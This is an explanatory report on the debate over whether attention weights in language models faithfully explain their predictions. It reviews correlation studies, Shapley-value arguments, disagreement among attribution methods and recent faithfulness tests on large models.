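# Is attention an explanation? The debate over attention weights in language models and the tests of their faithfulness

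## What is an attention weight, and why was it read as an explanation?

Attention is a component of neural networks that combines a sequence of vectors, usually one per word, into a single vector by taking a weighted average. The weights in that average are called attention weights. They are non-negative and sum to 1, and the network computes a new set for every input. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced the technique for translation, and by 2019 nearly every neural model of language used it. Attention improved accuracy, and it also let researchers shade each word by its weight to make an attention heatmap, which seems to show which words the prediction was based on.

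Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, came to disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that they largely do not. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on the definition of explanation, and that some of the tests behind the earlier paper's conclusion gave the testers too much freedom. Dozens of papers followed, most of them by 2021.

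### From words to a prediction

The main model in the 2019 experiments is a fairly small text classifier. Given a film review, for instance, it outputs the probability that the review is positive. It first replaces each word with a vector of numbers (300 numbers in most of Jain and Wallace's models). An encoder then turns these vectors into hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_T$, one for each of the $T$ positions in the text.

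The usual encoder was a BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network). One half reads the text from left to right and updates a running vector at every word. The other half does the same from right to left, and $h_t$ joins the two vectors at position $t$. So $h_t$ represents more than word $t$ alone, and much of the later argument depends on this. Bahdanau and colleagues, whose encoder was also bidirectional, stated that each such vector carries information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the words around position $t$.

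Next, a scoring function gives each hidden state a number $e_t$, and a function called softmax converts the scores into weights:

$$e_t = v^\top \tanh(W h_t + b), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} \exp(e_k)}$$

Here $W$, $b$ and $v$ are parameters that the model learns. In tasks with a second text, such as a question about a passage, the score also depends on a vector for that text. Finally the model takes the weighted sum of the hidden states and passes it to a classifier with its own learned parameters $\theta$:

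$$h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts all of these parts together so that $\hat{y}$ matches the correct labels. In the standard set-up, nobody gives the model correct attention weights, so it learns to produce whatever weights help it predict the labels.

In an invented example, the three-word review "a dull film" has hidden states $h_1 = (1, 0)$, $h_2 = (-3, 1)$ and $h_3 = (0, 1)$, with scores of 0, 2 and 1. The exponentials of the scores are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11, so the attention weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The weighted sum of the hidden states is about $(-1.9, 0.9)$. With $\theta = (1, -1)$, the classifier's score is about $-2.8$, and $\sigma(-2.8)$ is about 0.06, so the model gives the review a 6% chance of being positive. A heatmap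 of the weights would shade "dull" darkest.

That is a sensible explanation in this toy case, but the weight is only one factor in a position's contribution to the score. The contribution is $\alpha_t$ times $\theta \cdot h_t$, which comes to $+0.09$ for "a", $-2.66$ for "dull" and $-0.24$ for "film". The first position pushes the prediction towards "positive" and the other two push it towards "negative". The weights cannot show this difference because they are never negative.

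Transformers, the design behind today's large language models, use attention much more heavily. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent encoder and let every position attend to every other, an arrangement called self-attention. Each position produces a query, a key and a value, three vectors that come from multiplying its current vector by learned matrices. The score between two positions is the dot product of one's query with the other's key, and the weights average the values:

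$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The original model ran eight of these computations, called heads, side by side in each layer, and its encoder had six layers. The BiLSTM classifier has three attention weights for "a dull film". That transformer's encoder alone would have 432, nine for each of its 48 heads. Each layer also adds its input back to its output, so information can bypass attention altogether. Vaswani and colleagues nevertheless suggested, as a side benefit, that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and printed attention patterns that seemed to follow the grammar of the sentence.

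### Why the weights looked like an explanation

Attention started in machine translation. Earlier neural translation models compressed each source sentence into one fixed-length vector and did badly on long sentences. Bahdanau and colleagues instead computed a new weighted average of the source positions for each word of the translation. On English-to-French, with training sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) from 17.82 to 26.75.

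They read each weight as the probability that a given French word translates a given English one. Older translation systems had relied on such links, known as word alignments. When the model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the weight for "zone" fell on "Area", the third English word, and the weights for the next two French words moved back one word at a time. For the "l'" of "l'homme", the weights covered both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun. They wrote that plots of the weights show which source positions "were considered more important when generating the target word". A bilingual reader can check such a plot, because whether one word translates another is a matter of fact.

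Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, applied the idea to images. Their captioning model divided a picture into a 14-by-14 grid and computed a weight for each of the 196 cells at every word of the caption. They described a weight as the relative importance of a location in the blend. When they enlarged the grid of weights to the size of the picture, they found that the bright, highly weighted regions matched human intuition very well. They also thought the maps gave some sense of why the model made mistakes. They noted in passing that the image regions behind neighbouring cells overlap heavily, so a cell's vector describes more than its own patch, just as a hidden state describes more than its own word.

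By 2016, this reading was common enough that papers could state it without defending it. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, wrote that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Jain and Wallace quote these words as a summary of the commonly held view. But the original sentence adds that this holds at least for tasks that model an alignment between inputs and outputs, such as translation or summarization. A sentiment classifier has no such alignment because it outputs a single label, so nobody can confirm which word the label came from in the way a bilingual reader can match the words of a translation to its source.

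Jain and Wallace chose classification, question answering and inference between sentences because they thought people want explanations for these tasks more often than for translation. Their reason is fair, but their results therefore test an extension of the 2016 claim and provide little evidence about the claim as Li and colleagues wrote it.

Some researchers had doubts even in translation. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compared attention weights with the output of a conventional alignment program and found that the two sometimes differed. It concluded that attention arguably does not do the job that word alignment did in older systems. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) examined whether similar differences, for instance at the words "will" and "come", were errors or useful behaviour.

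Researchers continued to use attention as an explanation despite these doubts. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) lists papers that used it to explain single decisions, debug systems and pick out traits of a dataset. People on both sides of the later dispute had done something similar. Jain and Wallace admit in a footnote that one of them had earlier presented a form of attention as providing interpretability, and Wiegreffe had co-written a 2018 paper on a clinical model that used attention to explain the medical codes it predicted.

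This report distinguishes between faithful and plausible explanations. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its prediction. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made this distinction central to the debate. The match between attention maps and human intuition that impressed early researchers is evidence of plausibility. Faithfulness is harder to establish because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating it as an open problem.

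### The measuring tools

To test faithfulness, researchers needed other estimates of which words mattered, and ways to measure how much two predictions or two heatmaps differ. The toy review can illustrate all of these. For simplicity, we assume that each hidden state and score depends only on its own word, although in a BiLSTM, changing one word would alter all the hidden states.

Total variation distance (TVD) measures the change between two outputs. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities:

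$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i} |\hat{y}_{1i} - \hat{y}_{2i}|$$

If the probability of "positive" rises from 0.06 to 0.39, the probability of "negative" falls from 0.94 to 0.61, and the TVD is $\frac{1}{2}(0.33 + 0.33) = 0.33$.

Leave-one-out importance is the TVD that results from deleting a word and running the model again:

$$\Delta\hat{y}_t = \text{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(x_{-t}), \hat{y}(x)\big)$$

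where $x_{-t}$ is the text without word $t$. Without "dull", the scores 0 and 1 remain, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73, and the probability of "positive" rises to 0.39. The importance of "dull" is therefore 0.33. The same calculation gives 0.024 for "film" and 0.017 for "a". Li and colleagues had used a close relative of this measure in 2016, the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label.

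Gradient importance asks about a tiny change instead of a deletion. The input marks the presence of a word with a 1, and the measure is the slope of the output as that 1 varies:

$$g_t = \left| \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_{t,w}} \right|$$

where $w$ is the word at position $t$. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed while computing it, so that the slope reflects a change in the word under the same attention that the heatmap displays. Suppose a 1% increase in the input for "dull" makes $h_2$ 1% larger. The probability then drops by about 0.0014, and dividing by 0.01 gives an importance of 0.14. "Film" gets 0.013 and "a" gets 0.005.

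Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same words by counting pairs:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $n$ is the number of words, $C$ the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. Attention, leave-one-out and gradients all rank the toy review "dull", "film", "a", so tau is 1 between any two of them. Against a measure that ranked the words "dull", "a", "film", attention would agree on two pairs and disagree on one, which gives $\tau = (2-1)/3 = 0.33$. A value of 0 means no relation and $-1$ means opposite orders.

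Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how different two sets of attention weights are. It compares each set with their average $\bar{\alpha}$:

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}[\alpha_1 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}] + \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}[\alpha_2 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}], \qquad \text{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between two sets of attention weights is 0 when they are identical. It reaches its maximum, $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), when no position has weight in both sets, such as when one set puts all its weight on "a" and the other puts all its weight on "dull". Swapping the weights of "a" and "dull" in the example, from (0.09, 0.67, 0.24) to (0.67, 0.09, 0.24), gives a JSD of 0.25.

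The swap also moves the toy model's prediction from 0.06 to 0.52, a TVD of 0.46, so here a different heatmap comes with a different prediction. Jain and Wallace looked for the opposite pattern in trained models, a high JSD with a TVD close to zero.

### The exchange from 2019 to 2021

- February 2019: Jain and Wallace report that attention weights in BiLSTM models agree only weakly with gradient and leave-one-out importance, and that very different weights often leave the prediction almost unchanged.
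- June 2019: Serrano and Smith, working independently, set attention weights to zero in trained classifiers and observe the effect on the output. They conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".
- August 2019: Wiegreffe and Pinter publish their reply. It grew out of a blog post, and Jain and Wallace had already revised their paper in the discussion that followed the post. The reply accepts the finding of weak agreement. It rejects the argument from rearranged weights, because Jain and Wallace had cut the weights loose from the network that computes them, and it proposes four tests of its own.
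- 2019 to 2021: The question splits up. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, survey the results. Vashishth and colleagues (2019) find that the answer varies with the task, and looks better for attention when the input is a pair of texts. Brunner and colleagues (2020) show that part of a transformer's attention weights can have no effect on the output, which makes the weights non-identifiable: the output alone does not determine them. In April 2020 Jacovi and Goldberg turn to definitions and propose that researchers treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Others try to repair attention, by changing the hidden states or the training objective, or by training the weights to match words that people had marked as important.

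## Do attention weights agree with other measures of which words mattered?

If attention weights show which words a prediction depended on, they should roughly agree with other ways of finding those words. Jain and Wallace began by testing this. For every text in their test sets, they ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient importance and by leave-one-out importance, then computed Kendall's tau between the attention ranking and each of the other two. With a BiLSTM encoder, the agreement was weak, and average tau ranged from 0.05 to 0.47 depending on the dataset and the measure.

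### The set-up

In seven of the datasets, each text has one of two labels. SST (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, single sentences from film reviews) and IMDB (whole reviews) are labelled by sentiment. In the other five, the model predicts whether a tweet reports a bad reaction to a drug, whether a post from the 20 Newsgroups collection is about baseball or hockey, whether an AG News story is business or world news, whether a hospital discharge summary carries the code for diabetes, and whether a patient's anaemia is acute or chronic.

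The question-answering data consist of CNN articles, in which the model fills in a missing name, and three sets of artificial stories called bAbI, whose questions require one, two or three facts from the story. The last dataset, SNLI, contains pairs of sentences. The model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and its attention weights cover the words of the first.

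Jain and Wallace trained two main kinds of model on each dataset, one with the BiLSTM encoder and one with what they call an "average" encoder. The average encoder multiplies each word's vector by a learned matrix and sets negative entries to zero. A model with this encoder still learns attention weights and takes a weighted average of the hidden states, but each hidden state depends only on its own word.

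Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, to match the attention in the heatmap. Their gradient measure therefore misses any influence a word has by changing how much attention other words receive. Leave-one-out importance includes this influence, because the model recomputes everything after a word is deleted. It gave similar results, so fixing the weights probably doesn't explain the finding.

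### The numbers

The table gives the average tau between attention and each measure. Where Jain and Wallace report the classes separately, it gives the lowest and highest class averages.

| Dataset | Average length (words) | BiLSTM, gradients | Texts with significant tau (BiLSTM, gradients) | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Averaging encoder, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 58–59% | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
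| IMDB | 179 | 0.37 | 99–100% | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Drug-reaction tweets | 20 | 0.45 | 74–77% | 0.29–0.40 | 0.71 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 31–48% | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 81–93% | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 100% | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anaemia | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 100% | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN | 761 | 0.20 | 99% | 0.16 | 0.48 |
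| bAbI, one fact | 8 | 0.23 | 46% | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI, two facts | 67 | 0.17 | 57% | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| bAbI, three facts | 421 | 0.30 | 93% | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| SNLI | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 46–57% | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.37 means that the two rankings put about 68% of word pairs in the same order. At 0.08, the lower figure for 20 Newsgroups, the share is 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. At 0.65, the averaging encoder's figure on the same posts, it is about 82%.

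These are averages, and short texts vary a lot around them. On SST the standard deviation is about 0.2, so many sentences have a tau near 0.2 or 0.6. On IMDB it is only 0.07 or 0.08. The bAbI rows with two and three facts deserve less weight than the others because the low agreement there was measured on a BiLSTM that had not learned the task. It answered only 48% and 62% of those questions correctly.

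The significance column looks odd beside the rest. On CNN, tau averages only 0.20, yet it is statistically significant for 99% of articles. A significance test asks whether two unrelated rankings could easily produce a tau this far from zero, and the answer depends on the number of words $n$. For unrelated rankings, tau has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}$$

and a result is significant at the usual 5% level when it lies about two standard deviations from zero. For a 19-word sentence from SST the threshold is about 0.33, for a 761-word article it is 0.05, and for a 2,188-word discharge summary it is 0.03. A tau of 0.20 on a CNN article is therefore far beyond chance, even though the two rankings disagree about 40% of the pairs. Some relation between attention and importance almost always exists in long documents. It just isn't a close one.

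Other researchers have found similar levels of correlation. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, retrained BiLSTM models on three of the datasets and used a slightly different gradient measure. Their tau between attention and gradients was 0.36 on IMDB, 0.24 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.25 on SST. Between attention and leave-one-out scores, it was 0.31, 0.17 and 0.35 respectively. The very low earlier figure for 20 Newsgroups therefore partly reflects one particular trained model. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) also reports only modest correlations with gradients for BiLSTM models of hospital notes, and higher ones for simpler encoders.

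### Is the disagreement only about words that don't matter?

Kendall's tau gives every pair of words the same weight, but most words in a review matter very little. An IMDB review of 179 words has 15,931 pairs, of which only 1,735 include one of the ten most-attended words. If attention and gradients had the same top ten words in the same order but ranked the other 169 at random, tau would be only about 0.11, even though a reader of the heatmap would call the match excellent.

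Tau can't distinguish between two patterns that would fit the observed 0.37. The rankings might agree perfectly on the top 37 words and no better than chance below them, or they might agree loosely throughout and have different words at the top.

*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) illustrates the problem with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Two imaginary attribution methods give "great" a score of at least 0.80 and every other word 0.06 or less, but they rank the six minor words in opposite orders. The methods therefore disagree on the order of 15 of the 21 word pairs, and tau is −0.43. Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores instead of their ranks, is 0.99.

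The diabetes data may contain a real case of this. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few telltale words identify the positive class in both the diabetes data and the drug-reaction tweets, and that attention agrees better with the other measures in such cases. Their figures support this for the tweets, where tau with leave-one-out is 0.40 for the positive class and 0.29 for the negative. For diabetes, tau is lower for the positive class (0.38) than for the negative (0.44). But five decisive words in a summary of 1,858 words appear in only about 0.5% of the word pairs that tau compares, so tau would hardly change even if attention picked out all five.

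Jain and Wallace acknowledged that irrelevant words may depress tau, and they gave two replies. One is that gradients and leave-one-out importance agree with each other better than attention agrees with either of them. On average, the tau between those two measures was more than 0.2 higher than the tau between attention and leave-one-out, with SNLI as the only exception, and about 0.25 higher than the tau between attention and gradients. Noise from unimportant words should have lowered all of these numbers by a similar amount. (Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, found a similar gap with newer methods, though agreement among attribution methods turns out to be patchy in general.)

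In long texts, this reply rules out pure noise. The top words account for so few pairs that most of the extra agreement between gradients and leave-one-out must come from the minor words. These two measures therefore rank the minor words in a similar order, which attention does not share. But nobody would look at those words in a heatmap, and all three rankings could still have the same few words at the top.

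The other reply is that the averaging encoder scores much higher. Its tau between attention and leave-one-out was about 0.375 above the BiLSTM's on average, although the texts contain just as many unimportant words. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the averaging encoder builds much of the agreement in. When each hidden state depends only on its own word and the weights stay fixed, the slope of a two-class output is

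$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_{t,w}} = \hat{y}(1-\hat{y}) \cdot \alpha_t \cdot \left(\theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_{t,w}}\right)$$

The first factor is the same for every word, and the second is the attention weight itself. Leave-one-out has a similar form. Deleting word $t$ and rescaling the remaining weights shifts the weighted sum by

$$\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,(h_\alpha - h_t)$$

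so a word with a tiny weight nearly always gets a tiny importance as well. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, proved a related result for a one-layer attention model without a recurrent encoder. Even when the gradient also passes through the attention weights, every term contains $\alpha_t$. They note that this may explain part of the correlation and that it need not hold in deeper models.

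The averaging encoder is therefore a poor control for noise. Its arithmetic puts minor words in a similar order in both rankings, but nothing guarantees this in a BiLSTM, where each word can influence every hidden state. Meister and colleagues made a closer comparison within a single BiLSTM. When they measured gradients at the hidden states instead of the words, tau with attention rose to between 0.77 and 0.80 on all three datasets. This agreement is again partly automatic, because the attention weight is a factor in those gradients too. Still, the result shows that agreement is lost in the step from hidden states back to words, and that long texts don't by themselves keep tau low.

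### Measures that emphasise the top words

A more direct check uses a measure that minor words barely affect. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) called tau misleading for the reason above and computed Pearson's correlation between attention and gradients in ordinary LSTM models. They got 0.80 on IMDB, 0.71 on SST and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups, the dataset where Jain and Wallace had found almost no agreement. The two papers' figures can't be compared directly, because they come from different trained models and Pearson's correlation and tau are different scales. But a correlation of 0.72 suggests that attention and gradients are related.

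The same check gave worse results for attention on other tasks. Pearson's correlation was 0.58 on both CNN and SNLI, 0.39 on bAbI with three facts, 0.16 on bAbI with two, and 0.19 on identifying questions that mean the same thing. Noise among minor words is not a good explanation for the two lowest correlations.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) found weaker agreement in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*. They compared BiLSTM attention with five newer attribution methods on five datasets, and the average tau never exceeded 0.32. A footnote reports similar results with Pearson's correlation. These results are hard to reconcile with Mohankumar and colleagues' figures. The choice of attribution method may explain some of the difference, since Neely and colleagues did not test plain gradients. Mohankumar and colleagues also got lower correlations with integrated gradients, one of the five newer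 methods, than with plain gradients, but their 0.68 on IMDB is still high.

Comparing only the top few words would be closer to how people use a heatmap. Jain and Wallace accepted that agreement might be strong among those words, but said it was hard to choose how many to count and to correlate two lists that contain different words. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) compared six attribution methods, none of them attention, and found that the measured agreement depended on the number of words counted and that this effect varied between methods. Overlap also tends to rise automatically as the number of words counted approaches the length of the sentence.

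Jain and Wallace's replies therefore show that noise alone does not explain the weak correlations, but not that attention highlights the wrong words. For BiLSTM models, ranking all the words by attention is a poor guide to how they rank by gradients or leave-one-out. In sentiment and topic classification, the most heavily weighted words may well be among those with large gradients. The case against attention looks stronger in some of the question-answering and sentence-pair tasks.

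Wiegreffe and Pinter did not pursue the noise objection and called these experiments "convincing". They used the name "consistency" for the underlying assumption that attention can't be a valid explanation unless it correlates well with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace were more careful about this assumption than their title suggests. They wrote that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not a ground truth, and that how strong the correlation should be is subjective.

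## What does low agreement prove if importance measures disagree with one another?

A weak correlation with gradients or leave-one-out importance is evidence against attention only if those measures correctly identify which words matter. Jain and Wallace had a partial answer to this worry, because gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either. But measures can agree because they share the same flaw, and disagreement doesn't prove that one of them is wrong, since they may measure different things.

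### Measures that differ without any error

Suppose a model outputs 1 if a review contains "superb" or "wonderful", and 0 otherwise. One review contains both words. Deleting either word alone leaves the output at 1, so leave-one-out gives each an importance of 0, even though deleting both would change the output to 0.

Shapley values give a different result. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. Here the words are the team, and the payoff $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the words in the set $S$ are present. Add the words one at a time in some order, and credit each word with the change in output when it arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average credit over all $n!$ possible orders:

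$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \big[ v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R) \big]$$

where $P_i^R$ is the set of words that come before word $i$ in the order $R$. With two words there are two orders. If "superb" arrives first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and "wonderful" adds nothing. In the other order, "wonderful" gets all the credit. Each word therefore has a Shapley value of 0.5.

Neither leave-one-out nor Shapley values are wrong. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one word from the full text, and Shapley values divide the whole output among the words. The model here can be written as $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$, so the slope for $x_1$ is $1 - x_2$, which is 0 when both words are present. Gradients therefore agree perfectly with leave-one-out, and both give each word a score of zero even though the output depends on the pair. This weakens Jain and Wallace's control, since some of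 the agreement they found between gradients and leave-one-out may exist only because both measures start from the full text and change one word.

Redundant words can even reverse a ranking. If the model instead output 0.9 when either word was present, plus 0.1 when "funny" was present, leave-one-out would give 0, 0 and 0.1 for a review with all three words, ranking "funny" first. The Shapley values would be 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, ranking it last, so no attention heatmap could match both measures.

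### Are attention weights Shapley values?

Shapley values are an attractive standard for comparison because they are the only values that always add up to the payoff for the full set of words and also meet three conditions. A word that never changes the payoff gets 0, two words that always make the same difference get equal values, and when two payoffs are added together, so are the values.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that attention weights cannot be Shapley values except in degenerate cases. To prove this by contradiction, they assume that a position's Shapley value is the total attention it receives. Shapley values add up to the total payoff, so the payoff is then the total attention. A position that attends to others gives out weights that sum to 1, so it adds 1 to the payoff of every group it joins, and its Shapley value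 must be 1. All such positions would then have equal values, which contradicts the premise that some receive more attention than others. A position that only receives attention, such as an input word vector, adds nothing to any group, so its value must be 0 even though it receives attention.

This result is limited because the payoff in the proof is attention, not the model's prediction. The adding-up rule also fixes the payoff only for the full set of words, and any list of numbers is the set of Shapley values of a game in which each group's payoff is the sum of its members' numbers. The weights 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 from the review "a dull film" are the Shapley values of a game in which "a" and "dull" together have a payoff of 0.76, but that game has no connection to the prediction.

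Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's positive result has a similar limit. Attention flow treats a transformer's attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much can flow out of each word. They proved that these flows are Shapley values when the words are all in the same layer and the payoff is the total flow rather than the model's prediction. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) gives a related proof, calls the correspondence trivial, and argues that the original construction may violate the requirement that equivalent words get equal values. Neely and colleagues measured a tau of only 0.02 to 0.23 between attention flow and two common approximations of Shapley values for the prediction.

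Bibal and colleagues list the theorem among the arguments that attention is not explanation. It supports the more modest claim that nobody can assume attention weights have the guarantees of Shapley values. It doesn't show that the weights pick out the wrong words.

### How well do the newer methods agree?

Neely and colleagues tested the yardsticks themselves in *Order in the Court* and extended the analysis a year later in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*. They compared five attribution methods:

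- LIME hides random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs.
- Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real text.
- DeepLIFT compares the network's internal values with those for a blank input.
- Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP adapt integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, respectively, to approximate Shapley values.

They applied these methods to a BiLSTM of Jain and Wallace's design and to DistilBERT, a small transformer. DistilBERT has many sets of attention weights, so they used attention rollout, which multiplies the weights of successive layers to estimate how much each input word contributes to the final representation. For each of three training runs, they used 500 test texts per dataset. Jain and Wallace had also used three of the datasets, IMDB, SNLI and SST (here called SST-2). MNLI has sentence pairs like SNLI's, and the task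 in Quora is to decide whether two questions are duplicates.

The table averages their tau values over LIME, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. It leaves out the two SHAP methods because each is built on one of these three and therefore agrees with it.

| Dataset | BiLSTM: attention with the three methods | BiLSTM: the three methods with each other | DistilBERT: attention with the three methods | DistilBERT: the three methods with each other |
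|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| SST-2 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MNLI | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Quora | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| SNLI | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

For DistilBERT, the other importance measures barely agree with one another. On four of the five datasets, attention agrees with them slightly better than they agree among themselves. If low agreement were enough to reject attention here, it would also be enough to reject the measures it is compared with.

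With BiLSTMs, however, the three methods agree fairly well on the two sentiment datasets, and attention clearly differs from them. Jain and Wallace found the same pattern with older measures, and SNLI is an exception in both studies. Low agreement among all the measures therefore occurs mostly with transformers and pairs of texts. It is a much weaker defense of attention in the single-text BiLSTM classifiers that started the debate.

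Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention. Low agreement among methods was one of their three reasons. Another was the same problem of minor words. For one SST-2 sentence, nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically", yet the average tau was 0.01.

The other reason is that there may be no single correct ranking. One MNLI example pairs "But there are many more who still need our help" with "10,000 people still need our help". If two words in such a pair together decide whether one sentence follows from the other, it is unclear which should rank higher. A ranking greatly simplifies the model's behaviour, and several rankings might be equally faithful.

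This last argument is sound, but it doesn't account for all of the disagreement. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both meant to approximate Shapley values, yet on DistilBERT the tau between them was between 0.04 and 0.18. Either at least one of them is a poor approximation, or they rest on different assumptions that a user would need to know about.

Small changes to a model can also change the rankings. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when inputs carry overlapping information, as "very" and "good" do. One of its experiments created ten variants of DistilBERT by making small random changes to its weights. Of 59 pairs of neighbouring words, 88% swapped places in the importance ranking more than a tenth of the time. For variants made by ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the weights much less, the figure was 14.5%.

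### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The data scientists usually looked at the top five to ten features and counted it as disagreement if the methods chose different ones, ordered them differently, or gave them opposite signs. They did not count differences in the scores themselves, since 24 of the 25 considered scores from different methods incomparable.

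By these standards, disagreement was severe for text. Krishna and colleagues trained an LSTM to classify AG News stories and compared the top 11 words from six methods, none of which was attention. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top words held the same position in both lists. Plain gradients and gradients multiplied by the input, one of the closer pairs, shared 61% of their top words regardless of order. So the methods disagree even about which words matter most.

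In a second study, 25 participants compared pairs of explanations for a model that predicts criminal defendants' risk scores. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP, another approximation of Shapley values, in 67% of the cases where it was an option, and gradients multiplied by the input in 7%. They often chose a method because it had better theory or a more recent paper behind it, or because its explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five described no way of resolving them, and two suggested measuring fidelity to the model. The study was small, but it found no sign of an accepted standard against which anyone could have judged attention.

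Neely and colleagues' own advice in 2022 partly has the same problem. They recommended trying several methods and having people check which explanations fit their intuition, alongside other diagnostic tests. The intuition check measures plausibility, but a model can be right for reasons that nobody finds intuitive.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a stricter condition, under which disagreement is informative only if the methods explain the same output and make the same choices, such as how to represent a missing word and what to use as the blank input. Otherwise they compute different quantities, and we should expect them to disagree. Attention can't meet this condition, because an attention weight is not defined as an effect on any output.

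*Contrast-CAT* (2025) compares the rankings that each method produces when asked to explain different possible classes for the same text. Raw attention and attention rollout gave nearly identical rankings across classes (tau close to 1), while several methods that combine attention with gradients gave almost unrelated ones. Some of the low agreement between attention and gradients may therefore arise because gradients concern a particular class and attention doesn't. That is a reason not to treat the correlation as an error rate, but it also limits attention's usefulness for explaining why the model chose one class over another.

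### Large language models and tests with known answers

Recent work on larger models has not produced an agreed standard for judging importance measures. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compares attention, gradient and perturbation methods on Llama and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Its tests randomly blank out words, with probabilities based on their importance scores, and measure how much the model's output changes.

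Huang and Chan first found a flaw in an earlier version of these tests. On IMDB reviews, random importance scores beat every established method they compared at identifying words sufficient for the prediction. The random scores were higher on average, so the test kept about 80 words for them and only 8 to 21 for the established methods. When Huang and Chan made the test keep the same expected number of words for every method, random scores came last on this measure, but no method was clearly best. With Llama, attention averaged 0.493 and the best method averaged 0.505.

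When the test removed the important words instead, attention with Llama averaged 0.768, slightly below the 0.779 for random scores. BoolQ alone caused that result, since on the other four datasets attention averaged 0.57 and random scores averaged 0.50. Even whether attention beats chance can depend on the test and the dataset.

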